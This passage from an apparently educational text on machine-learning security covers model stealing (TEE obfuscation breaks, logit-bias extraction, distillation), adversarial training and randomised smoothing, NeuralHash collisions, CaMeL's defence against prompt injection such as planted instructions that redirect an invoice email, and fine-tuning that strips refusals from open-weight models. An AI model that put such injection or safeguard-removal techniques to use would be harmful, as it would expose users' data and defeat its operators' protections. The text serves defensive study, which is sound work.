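Banning accounts makes false alarms much more serious. If 0.1% of a seller's ordinary photographs triggered an alarm, independently of one another, a seller with 1,000 photographs would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Under Chen and colleagues' design, that seller would lose the account. An operator could wait for several alarms before closing an account, but an attacker could then make more queries from each account.

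Bans are most useful against long attacks. If the operator closed an account after every 50 queries, the 660,000-query attack on Anthropic's filter would use up 13,200 accounts. Sabolić and colleagues' adapted one-bit attack, tested on 13 requests against a less specialised filter, typically needed 1,100 to 1,900 queries, which would take 22 to 38 accounts. Their defender had no account data, so the experiments don't show how many attacks such bans would stop.

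A rate limit has a similar effect without closing anyone's account. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the adapted NES attack on CIFAR-10 would take 16 days from one account, or one day from 16 accounts. The delay helps the defender only if the store still holds the first queries when the last ones arrive.

Both measures depend on how easily an attacker can get new accounts. Requiring a phone number or credit card makes each account more expensive and can also show the operator that several accounts belong to the same person. But every honest customer has to pass the same check, and it does little against transfer attacks, which need only one account.

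## What does exposing part of a model give away?

Query monitoring works only if the queries reach the operator. Suppose the marketplace puts its firearm classifier in its phone app so that sellers learn immediately whether a photograph is acceptable. Its servers run the same classifier again after upload, in case a seller alters the app to skip the check. The classifier is now stored on the seller's phone, and anyone who can read the phone's memory can copy the weights.

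The marketplace could run the app's classifier inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor, so that the seller would see only labels. But most TEEs have little memory and can't use the graphics processor (GPU) that makes neural networks fast. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran ResNet18, a common image classifier, on a desktop computer with an Intel TEE. It handled 289 images a second on the GPU and fewer than eight inside the TEE. Developers have therefore looked for ways to hide only part of a model.

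### Choosing which layers to hide

Zhang and colleagues found five approaches in the literature and tested one system of each kind. They focused on two attacks that don't involve fooling the classifier. In model stealing, the attacker builds a copy of the model that does the same job. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular image was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that someone was a patient at a certain hospital.

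The attacker knows the architecture, sees only labels, and can send fewer queries than 1% of the number of training images, or under 500 for CIFAR-10. To steal a model, the attacker:

1. downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture;
2. replaces its weights with the target's wherever the target's are exposed;
3. trains the result on the target's answers.

If the TEE hides everything, the attacker has to skip the second step. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It also shows the average over 12 combinations of network and dataset, as a multiple of the result with everything hidden.

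| System | What the TEE hides | Accuracy of stolen copy | Average multiple | Membership guesses correct | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 96% | 4.28 | 70% | 1.39 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 88% | 3.92 | 65% | 1.28 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 94% | 4.03 | 67% | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 90% | 3.91 | 59% | 1.25 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 93% | 3.76 | 53% | 1.16 |
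| ShadowNet | Layers without weights, while disguising the rest | 92% | 4.28 | 70% | 1.39 |
| TEESlice | Small parts trained on private data | 31% | 1.23 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Full hiding | Everything | 20% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |

The first five systems did little to prevent theft. SOTER gave some protection against membership inference, where random guessing is right 50% of the time. ShadowNet did no better on average than hiding nothing, because the attacker could undo its disguise for about 95% of the weights.

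The multiples for theft depend on the attacker having only a small number of queries. An attacker with many more could build a better copy of a fully hidden model, which would narrow the gap.

Hiding more layers helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for how many are enough. They hid ResNet18's layers in a trusted execution environment (TEE), starting from the last layer. On a set of face photographs, this worked as well as hiding every layer once the TEE did 37% of the computation. On the other three datasets, the TEE had to do all of the computation.

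### Why public models help a thief

Developers usually build a classifier by adjusting the weights of a public model using private data, rather than training one from scratch. This changes weights throughout the network, so nearly any exposed layer contains something private. The public model also gives the attacker a good first guess at the layers that aren't exposed. If only the last layer is missing, a few hundred labelled images may be enough to train a replacement.

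Zhang and colleagues' fix, TEESlice, separates the private part of the model before training. The developer attaches small layers called slices to the public model and trains only the slices, using the private data. The developer then removes the least important slices for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The GPU runs the public layers, whose weights the attacker could have downloaded anyway, and the TEE runs the slices.

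The GPU must not see the values that pass between layers, since these depend on the slices. The TEE therefore adds a random mask r to the values h before sending them out. A public layer g without its non-linear step is linear, so the TEE can remove the mask's effect afterwards:

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

Someone has to calculate g(r) beforehand. The mask is secure if it is random and the TEE never uses it again.

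With TEESlice, the TEE did about 5% of the computation on average, and ResNet18 handled 47 to 65 images a second. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.9% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100, though some other combinations of model and dataset lost no accuracy. The main limitation is that the developer has to plan for TEESlice before training.

In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to protect models that developers have already trained. They give high scores to blocks of weights that matter to the classifier's decisions and respond to different parts of the image than the same blocks in the public model. They then simulate a theft and hide the highest-scoring blocks until the stolen copy is at most one percentage point more accurate than it would be if the whole model were hidden.

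Sun and colleagues found that hiding about 8% of ResNet18's weights protected it on CIFAR-100 about as well as hiding all of them, while hiding the four deepest layers, which hold over 85% of the weights, did not. When they hid only selected weights across four networks and four datasets, theft was 1.03 times as successful as with full hiding, and membership inference was no more successful. However, they used the same kind of attack to choose the hidden weights and to test the result, so a thief with a better attack might get more from the exposed weights. They tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work.

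### Disguising a language model's weights

Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying inputs by large weight matrices. Several recent systems have the GPU do this work with disguised weights. To get XW, where X is the input and W the weights, the TEE sends the GPU a disguised matrix W̃, gets back XW̃, and undoes the disguise. Undoing it has to take much less work than calculating XW, or using the GPU would save the TEE little work.

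One disguise that takes little computation is to shuffle the columns of W and multiply each by a secret number. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can undo this without searching through the possible column orders, which are far too numerous to try for a matrix with 768 columns. Each column can be drawn as an arrow, and shuffling and scaling don't change any arrow's direction. Adjusting a public model on private data also barely changes the directions. The attacker can therefore match each disguised column to the public model's column closest in direction, then correct the lengths with a little training. The stolen models did 1.67 times as well as copies made when the whole model was hidden, compared with 1.70 times for unprotected models.

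Wang and colleagues proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which turns each column wᵢ into

w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

before shuffling. Here pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers, and v is a secret arrow that all the columns share. Their own attack then did only about 10% better than under full hiding. They also argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounts to solving "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

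Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke it without querying the model. Because every column contains a multiple of v, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition can find v's direction from the disguised matrix. The attacker then removes the part of each column that lies along v, which eliminates qᵢv. In a 768-dimensional space this leaves 767 dimensions, plenty for matching the columns to the public model's. The attack matched at least 99.92% of them, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

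Liu and colleagues also found that the argument for ArrowCloak's hardness runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors, but Wang and colleagues had shown only that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a form similar to that problem's.

The defender could use more secret arrows. On BERT-base, a small language model, increasing the number of arrows from 64 to 512 reduced the rebuilt model's agreement with the original from 96% to 48%, about what guessing would give on this two-class task. But the TEE has to undo the effect of every arrow. For a 768-by-768 matrix and 512 arrows, that takes about 790,000 multiplications per row of input, more than the 590,000 in the original calculation.

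Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight disguises in seven published systems are all special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

In the formula, S changes a few entries, L adds multiples of a few secret vectors, D scales the columns, and Π shuffles them. One attack worked against all five systems tested and against the full formula. The stolen models were on average 90% accurate, compared with 91% for unprotected models and 63% when the whole model was hidden. One of the five systems was LoRO, for which Xiong (2025) had reported that model stealing reached only 0.94 times the baseline accuracy.

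Some systems regularly change how they disguise a model's weights so that an attacker can't study one version for long. These changes can also help the attacker, who gets several versions of the same weights and can look for what they have in common. Zhou and colleagues needed four versions to remove L.

The paper also proposes a new disguise that mixes both rows and columns. On average, it reduced the stolen models' accuracy to the level seen when the whole model is hidden, though in one case the copy was still 1.31 times as accurate as that. The paper acknowledges that the new disguise was tested only against its own attack, which was built for the older formula.

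**Reused masks.** Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attacked the masks that hide values on their way to the GPU. Calculating a new mask's effect for every input takes too long, so some systems store a small set of masks with their effects and combine them in random proportions. With ten stored masks, for example, every new mask is a mixture of those ten. An attacker who records enough traffic can work out which mixtures are possible and separate them from the real values. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weight language model, in about six minutes. Their attack doesn't need a public model for comparison, so training the model from scratch wouldn't prevent it.

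In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that existing disguises are either secure but slow or fast but insecure. A GPU with its own TEE would remove the need for a disguise, but Liu and colleagues say that mature versions are largely limited to recent NVIDIA server chips. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a design for phones that uses the TEE in Arm processors and has to balance speed against the memory the weights take up. These comparisons assume that the TEE keeps its contents secret, and most of the studies explicitly exclude attacks that infer them from signals such as timing.

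### Rebuilding a model from its answers

Even a fully hidden model reveals something through its outputs. Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used those outputs to extract part of several commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

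z = Wh

If a model's final hidden vector h has 1,024 numbers and its output matrix W turns h into scores for 50,000 tokens, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the 1,024 columns of W. An attacker who collects a few thousand score lists will find that only 1,024 of them are linearly independent, and so learn the model's internal width. Singular value decomposition then recovers W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

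OpenAI's interface returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score. The attackers used a large bias to push each token into that group, then subtracted the bias to get the token's original score relative to a reference token. For under $20, they extracted the last layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

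OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The simplest fix is to stop customers from combining biases with returned scores. An attacker can still find scores by adjusting a bias until the chosen token changes, but this takes many more queries. The attack doesn't recover the earlier layers, so a query-only attacker still can't use it to calculate gradients through the whole model.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but not its weights, by training another model on its answers. The copy is poor when the attacker can make only a few queries, as the full-hiding results above show, but it can be very capable when they can make many. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it had trained a 32-billion-parameter open model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. In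 February 2026, Anthropic said that three other companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

### When a copy is good enough to attack with

To fool a classifier, an attacker needs a substitute model whose errors carry over to the target, which is different from an accurate copy. Zhang and colleagues measured this carry-over separately from accuracy. Across five networks and four datasets, they ran projected gradient descent with ε = 0.03 on each stolen copy and tried the resulting images on the original model.

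When the whole model was hidden, 4% to 27% of the adversarial examples worked on the original, compared with 95% to 100% under DarkneTZ, which hides only the last layer. The figure for SOTER was above 92% in all but one of the 20 combinations. For Magnitude, it was above 80% in all but two, where the theft had largely failed.

**A copy that often disagrees with the original can still produce adversarial examples that fool it.** On CIFAR-100, the copy of an AlexNet classifier protected by DarkneTZ agreed with the original on only 52% of test images, but 95% of its adversarial examples fooled the original. On the face photographs, a copy of a fully hidden AlexNet agreed with the original on 49% of images, but only 9% of its adversarial examples worked. The datasets differ, but the first copy's examples probably worked more often because it contained nearly all of the original's layers and so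 responded to the same patterns in an image.

Sun and colleagues tested TensorShield against theft and membership inference but not evasion. A copy that has 92% of the original's weights but classifies badly might still be good enough for designing evasion attacks on the original.

An attacker with enough data can also use a copy built only from the model's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did. For language models, attackers can use similar public filters instead of a copy, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their transfer attack.

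### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. A neural network on the phone, NeuralHash, would reduce each photograph to 96 bits, and resized or slightly edited versions were supposed to give the same bits. Two unrelated images with the same bits are a collision, which could cause a false match.

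Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in its software. On 18 August, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published instructions for extracting it and running it on an ordinary computer. Within hours, Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel Labs, posted a collision between a picture of a dog and a patch of grey noise.

Finding an image that matches a given set of 96 random bits by trial and error would take about 2⁹⁶ attempts. NeuralHash makes the task much easier because each bit is the sign of a number that the network calculates. That number has a useful gradient, although its sign does not, so an attacker with the weights can move all 96 numbers toward the required signs at once.

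Apple said the extracted version was not the final one and several parts of the system would remain hidden. The phone would hold the database only in encrypted form, no one would review an account until it had about 30 matches, and a second, secret hash on Apple's servers would check those matches. These measures would make it harder to get an innocent person reported, but they wouldn't stop someone from slightly altering a forbidden photograph so that its NeuralHash changes, because the second hash would check only photographs that had already matched the first. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

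### Giving away code that reveals nothing

Program obfuscation, described earlier as a way to hide a backdoor, could also protect a company that hands over its entire program. *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (Saxena and Wyseur, 2008) describes the usual goal, which is that someone with the obfuscated program can work out only what they could have worked out by sending queries to the original. If this were possible for a classifier, a white-box attacker would be no better off than a query-only attacker.

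Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program. Their argument uses a program that contains two secret numbers, α and β, and a secret message. The program returns β if its input is α, and 0 if its input is any other number. If its input is another program, it runs that program on α and prints the message if the result is β.

Anyone with the code can run the program with its own code as the input. That code returns β when run on α, so the program will print the message, however well someone has disguised the code. To get the message, a query-only attacker would have to write a program that turns α into β without knowing either number.

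This program is contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular classifier. Cryptographers can obfuscate some very simple programs, such as one that checks a password. But Saxena and Wyseur prove a broader limit, which applies to any program that nobody can approximately reconstruct from queries. However one defines obfuscation, every such program has some use that is secure against query-only attackers but not against someone who has the obfuscated code.

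A query-only attacker can't produce a working copy of such a program, but someone with the obfuscated version already has one and can sell it without understanding how it works. A TEE can at least tie a model to one device.

Neither perfect obfuscation nor a perfect TEE would limit the number of queries. The label-only attack HopSkipJump often needs only about 1,000 queries per image on undefended CIFAR-10 networks. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured for ResNet18, these would take about two minutes with the whole classifier inside the TEE and 16 seconds with TEESlice, so the faster protection also speeds up the attack. The seller would pay no query fees, face no rate limit, and could run the whole search with the phone offline, so the marketplace's servers would receive only the finished photograph.

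## What holds when the attacker sees the whole system?

A marketplace that can't keep its classifier secret can still try to remove the errors an attacker would look for. Adversarial training makes such errors rarer, and randomised smoothing can prove that none exist close to a given image. For language-model agents, enforced permissions limit the damage an error can do. All three are meant to work even if the attacker knows the weights and the design, as long as the defender still runs the system.

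### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put in this form in 2017, looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst altered version of each image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ, within the budget ε, that raises the loss most. The developer trains the model to minimise that loss, which is the outer minimum. E is the average over the training images x and their labels y.

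For the linear classifier from the earlier example, the inner maximum can be calculated exactly. The worst change lowers a rifle photograph's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which was 0.031 × 30.72, or 0.95. Adversarial training therefore favours weights for which this sum is small. Suppose 300 of the 3,072 pixel values, perhaps those along the barrel, are the most informative, and training gives each a weight of 0.03 or −0.03 and the rest a weight of zero. The sum is now 9, and the worst change lowers the score by only 0.28. A rifle photograph that scores 0.4 before the attack scores 0.12 after it and is still blocked. But the classifier now ignores any faint evidence in the other 2,772 values, so it will make more mistakes on ordinary photographs that were already hard to classify.

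A deep network has no such formula, so the developer runs a real attack at every step of training:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run projected gradient descent on each one, using the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the new weights.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trains networks against an attack that takes ten steps of two brightness levels each and can change a pixel value by at most eight levels in total. Each training step therefore takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. If the attack used in training is too weak, the network may learn to resist only that attack, as happened with thermometer encoding.

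### How robust the best models are

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use gradients and the fourth, Square, does not. To exclude defences that only make gradients useless, the ranking accepts only models with generally non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which can lower a model's score.

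| Images | Budget (ε) | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Undefended network | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Best from 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Current leader (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | Current leader | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.016 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.016 | Current leader | 78.6% | 59.7% |

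Bartoldson and colleagues' network leads on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network, seemed for a while to have beaten it, scoring 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench now lists MeanSparse at 73.10%, slightly below the original network, because a stronger attack used BPDA to approximate gradients through steps that block them.

Larger models have done better on ImageNet, although RobustBench's table of downloadable models doesn't include them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a billion-weight network on more than a billion web images and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with the same budget. To reduce the computation needed, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished on full-size images with a three-step attack. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial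 Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54%.

The table understates how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The CIFAR-10 leader is only a point less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended network, but it is several times larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Many of the CIFAR-100 comparisons use a similar design rather than the same one, and counting only exact matches reduces that gap to 14 points.

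A developer can choose how much accuracy on ordinary images to give up for accuracy on attacked ones. When Wang and colleagues finished training a mid-sized network with a one-step attack, it classified 75.0% of ordinary ImageNet images and 50.6% of attacked ones correctly. When they used a three-step attack instead, the figures were 73.0% and 52.5%.

It is unclear how much further robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can rise. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results to predict that it will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on images altered to fool the leading network, because the alteration had made the original label wrong in roughly one image in ten. Such images count against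 the classifier in the ranking, but they would not help an attacker who needs people to recognise the original object, such as a seller whose buyers must recognise a rifle.

The scores may also be somewhat too high. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that some of the synthetic images used for training closely resemble the test images. It also reports that training on just the most similar 1% could give about the same robustness as training on the whole set.

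Robust accuracy is also an average over photographs, and a seller can choose which photograph to use. If a white-box attack fails on 73.7% of photographs, and results are independent across photographs, a seller with ten photographs of the same rifle has about a 95% chance that the attack works on at least one. The seller can find out which one before posting any of them. Photographs of the same rifle are probably similarly easy or hard to attack, so the real chance would be lower.

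### What a query-only attacker can still do

A query-only attacker can do no better against these models than the best white-box attacker, by the earlier inequality. Djilani and colleagues measured how much worse existing query-only attacks do. The table gives attack success rates against three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, again with ε = 0.016.

| Attack | What it uses | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
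|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Weights | 50.5% | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square | Scores | 20.6% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | Labels | 4.6% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| TREMBA | Substitutes and queries | 4.1% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Substitutes and queries | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| LGV | A substitute only | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Hiding the weights of a robust model still helps. If the ResNet-50's weights leak, the best attack's success rate rises from 16% to 44%. Even then, the best attack fails on more than half of the images, whereas a classifier that relied on secrecy alone would have no defence after a leak.

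TREMBA, BASES and LGV did so badly here, after succeeding more than 80% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50, because their substitutes were ordinary networks. Quadrupling the query budgets of TREMBA and BASES didn't close the gap. Robust substitutes helped more. When Djilani and colleagues added two adversarially trained networks to the substitutes for BASES, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, higher than Square's and nearly half of AutoAttack's. Across all the attacks and robust targets, robust substitutes raised success rates by an average of about six percentage points.

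The likely reason is that robust networks have similar gradients. Djilani and colleagues found on 1,000 images that a robust target's gradients aligned better with those of robust substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even when the robust networks had very different designs. Anyone can download such substitutes from RobustBench, so researchers who publish a robust model also help people who attack other robust models. But the attacker has to guess correctly whether the target is defended, because robust substitutes do worse than ordinary ones against an undefended target.

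A high rank under AutoAttack doesn't always mean better protection against query-only attackers. The second-ranked ImageNet model in this study combines a robust network with an ordinary one to regain some accuracy on unaltered images. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is vulnerable to attacks prepared on ordinary substitute models.

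### Proving that no attack exists nearby

A robust accuracy of 73.7% means only that the attacks tried so far failed on that share of images. Randomised smoothing can give a proof instead. The defender:

1. makes many copies of the photograph and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ;
2. runs the classifier on all the copies;
3. returns the class that gets the most votes.

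Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning class can't change as long as the attacker changes the photograph by less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

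Suppose σ = 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies of a rifle photograph get the label "firearm" while 10% get "toy". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and a tenth of the cloud lies on the "toy" side of the border between "firearm" and "toy". Changing the photograph moves the whole cloud. The votes change fastest if the border is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. In that case, a move of 0.3 cuts the share of "firearm" votes from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 cuts it to 50%, a tie. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with the same starting votes, no other shape of border would let the attacker win with a smaller move. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the shape of the network's real border.

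**The guarantee holds against every attacker who stays within the radius**, even one who knows the weights and σ and has unlimited computing power. Only the random numbers must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew them in advance could search for a photograph that fails with that particular noise. Qin and colleagues' noise defence also added fresh noise to each query, but it didn't take a vote over many noisy copies, so it could only slow some attacks.

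The radius measures Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it can't be compared directly with ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of almost 3 brightness levels per value, while the standard budget on RobustBench is 8. In a 299-by-299-pixel photograph, the same radius covers less than a third of one level.

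The proof applies only within the radius, so it doesn't cover a rotated photograph, a tighter crop or a new picture of the same rifle unless the difference is that small. It also doesn't show that the original answer was right. Adversarial training has similar gaps. When Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog, an undefended network classified 74% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified only 22% to 39% correctly. Averaged over many kinds of image damage, though, adversarial training did help.

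The defender also has to estimate pA by counting votes. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 with σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 1.91. ResNet18 on a desktop GPU, at the 289 images a second measured earlier, takes about three and a half seconds to classify 1,000 copies and almost six minutes to classify 100,000.

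More noise gives a larger certified radius for the same votes, but it makes the photographs harder to recognise, so the votes become less one-sided and ordinary accuracy falls. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Neither method transfers easily to language-model agents, which read emails and web pages and can use tools such as email and file storage. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a web page can write as much text as they like, so the attack is not limited to a small set of changes that defenders could train against or certify against. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that careful prompts and extra training give no formal guarantees and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

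An alternative is to assume that the injection will fool the model, and to restrict what happens next. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two language models, one that decides what to do and never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) built on this idea with a system called CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning".

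Suppose an employee of the marketplace asks an agent to send the March invoice to the company's accountant, whose address is in a shared notes file. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, along these lines:

```
notes   = read_file("shared notes")
address = ask_reader("accountant's email address", notes)
invoice = read_file("March invoice")
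send_email(address, invoice)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code and not a language model, runs the program and calls the tools. On the second line, it passes the notes to the quarantined model, which finds the address and returns it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter gives every value labels, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. It checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call.

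An attacker who can edit the shared notes might try several things:

- **Adding an instruction to delete all the files.** The quarantined model may obey, but it has no tools, and its answer can't add a line to the program.
- **Replacing the accountant's address with their own.** The program runs as planned and would send the invoice to the attacker. Willison's two models wouldn't stop this. In CaMeL, the invoice's label lists who may read it, and if the attacker isn't on the list, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee to approve it.
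- **Adding a false statement about the accountant.** If the employee had asked for a summary of the notes, the summary could repeat the lie. No tool call breaks a rule, so CaMeL doesn't intervene.

An attacker who knows both models' weights could use gradients to find text that makes the quarantined model return any answer they want. This wouldn't defeat the first two protections, because the interpreter already treats everything that model returns as untrusted. Ball and colleagues' proof that a fast filter can miss a hidden request doesn't apply to CaMeL, because CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an injection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the method works even when the developer can't access the model's internals.

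### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence, and typically used almost three times as many tokens. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, it stopped nearly all of the benchmark's injection attacks. This result matters less than it would for a learned filter, because the argument for CaMeL's security depends on the interpreter and the policies being correct, and testing fixed attacks is a poor way to find mistakes in either.

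The design doesn't suit some tasks, such as reading an email and doing whatever it says, because the planning model can't write a program for steps that only the email contains. Letting the email supply the steps would also let an attacker supply them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, but better planning won't help with tasks like this one.

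Someone also has to write the policies. A policy that lets the agent email anyone would let the invoice go to the attacker, while a very strict one would require approval so often that the employee would stop reading the requests. Even with a good policy, the attacker can influence choices that the policy permits, for example by changing the notes so that the agent sends the accountant the wrong month's invoice.

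Information can also leak through the program's behaviour. If a program downloads a picture from an outside website once for every unpaid invoice, the website's owner can learn the number of invoices by counting the downloads, although the program never sends that number. Errors can also reveal information when they stop the program at a point that depends on private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* considers Python a poor choice partly for this reason. Python's exceptions can change the order in which a program runs, and its variables can change type, so it is hard to prove in advance where information will flow. The paper recommends a language designed to allow such checks before the program runs.

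Two recent projects extend the design. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before any tool runs. For example, a rule can forbid sending a file before the user has approved it, or require that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL to groups of agents that pass work to one another. In one of its examples, an injection passes from a tool to a database agent and then to the agent that coordinates the others. CaMeL treats the injected text as untrusted in both agents, so the text can't change what either does next.

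### Rules and learned filters

Both CaMeL and a safeguard pipeline check a language model, but CaMeL uses rules enforced by an interpreter, while the pipeline uses a learned filter. An attacker can search for wording that a learned filter misjudges, as Nasr and colleagues' search attack did. A rule that only certain people may receive an invoice gives the same result however the attacker words the request. An attacker who reads the interpreter's code may find a bug in it, but the developer can fix that bug without retraining a model.

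A rule works only if the developer can say in advance which actions are allowed. That is possible for invoices, payments and files. It is much harder for a chatbot whose user asks for a nerve-agent recipe, because the same person makes the request and reads the answer, and the harm comes from the text's meaning. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does nothing to stop a jailbreak. To stop one, the operator still needs a model that refuses or a filter that can detect harmful text.

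## What holds when the attacker has a copy of the weights?

A safeguard pipeline, CaMeL's interpreter and the vote in randomised smoothing are programs that the defender runs alongside a model. Someone who has a language model's weights can run the model without these programs. Rate limits and bans don't apply either, because the developer receives no queries. The only protections left are what the model refuses to do and what it doesn't know. Both depend on the weights, which the attacker can change.

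A thief and someone who downloads an open-weight model get the same kind of file, but a release makes it available to everyone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that this matters even for people who couldn't alter a model themselves, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. The developer can't recall the original or the altered version, or force people to install a safer one.

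### How easily refusals come off

Developers usually train a language model on an enormous amount of text before teaching it, late in training, to refuse harmful requests. Further training can undo these refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Eight involved further training and one changed the model's internal activations.

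The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An altered model that has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker, so they counted only versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Larger models were no more resistant. Under the same attack, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

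Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. A company that adapts a model for its customers may therefore accidentally remove some of the model's safeguards.

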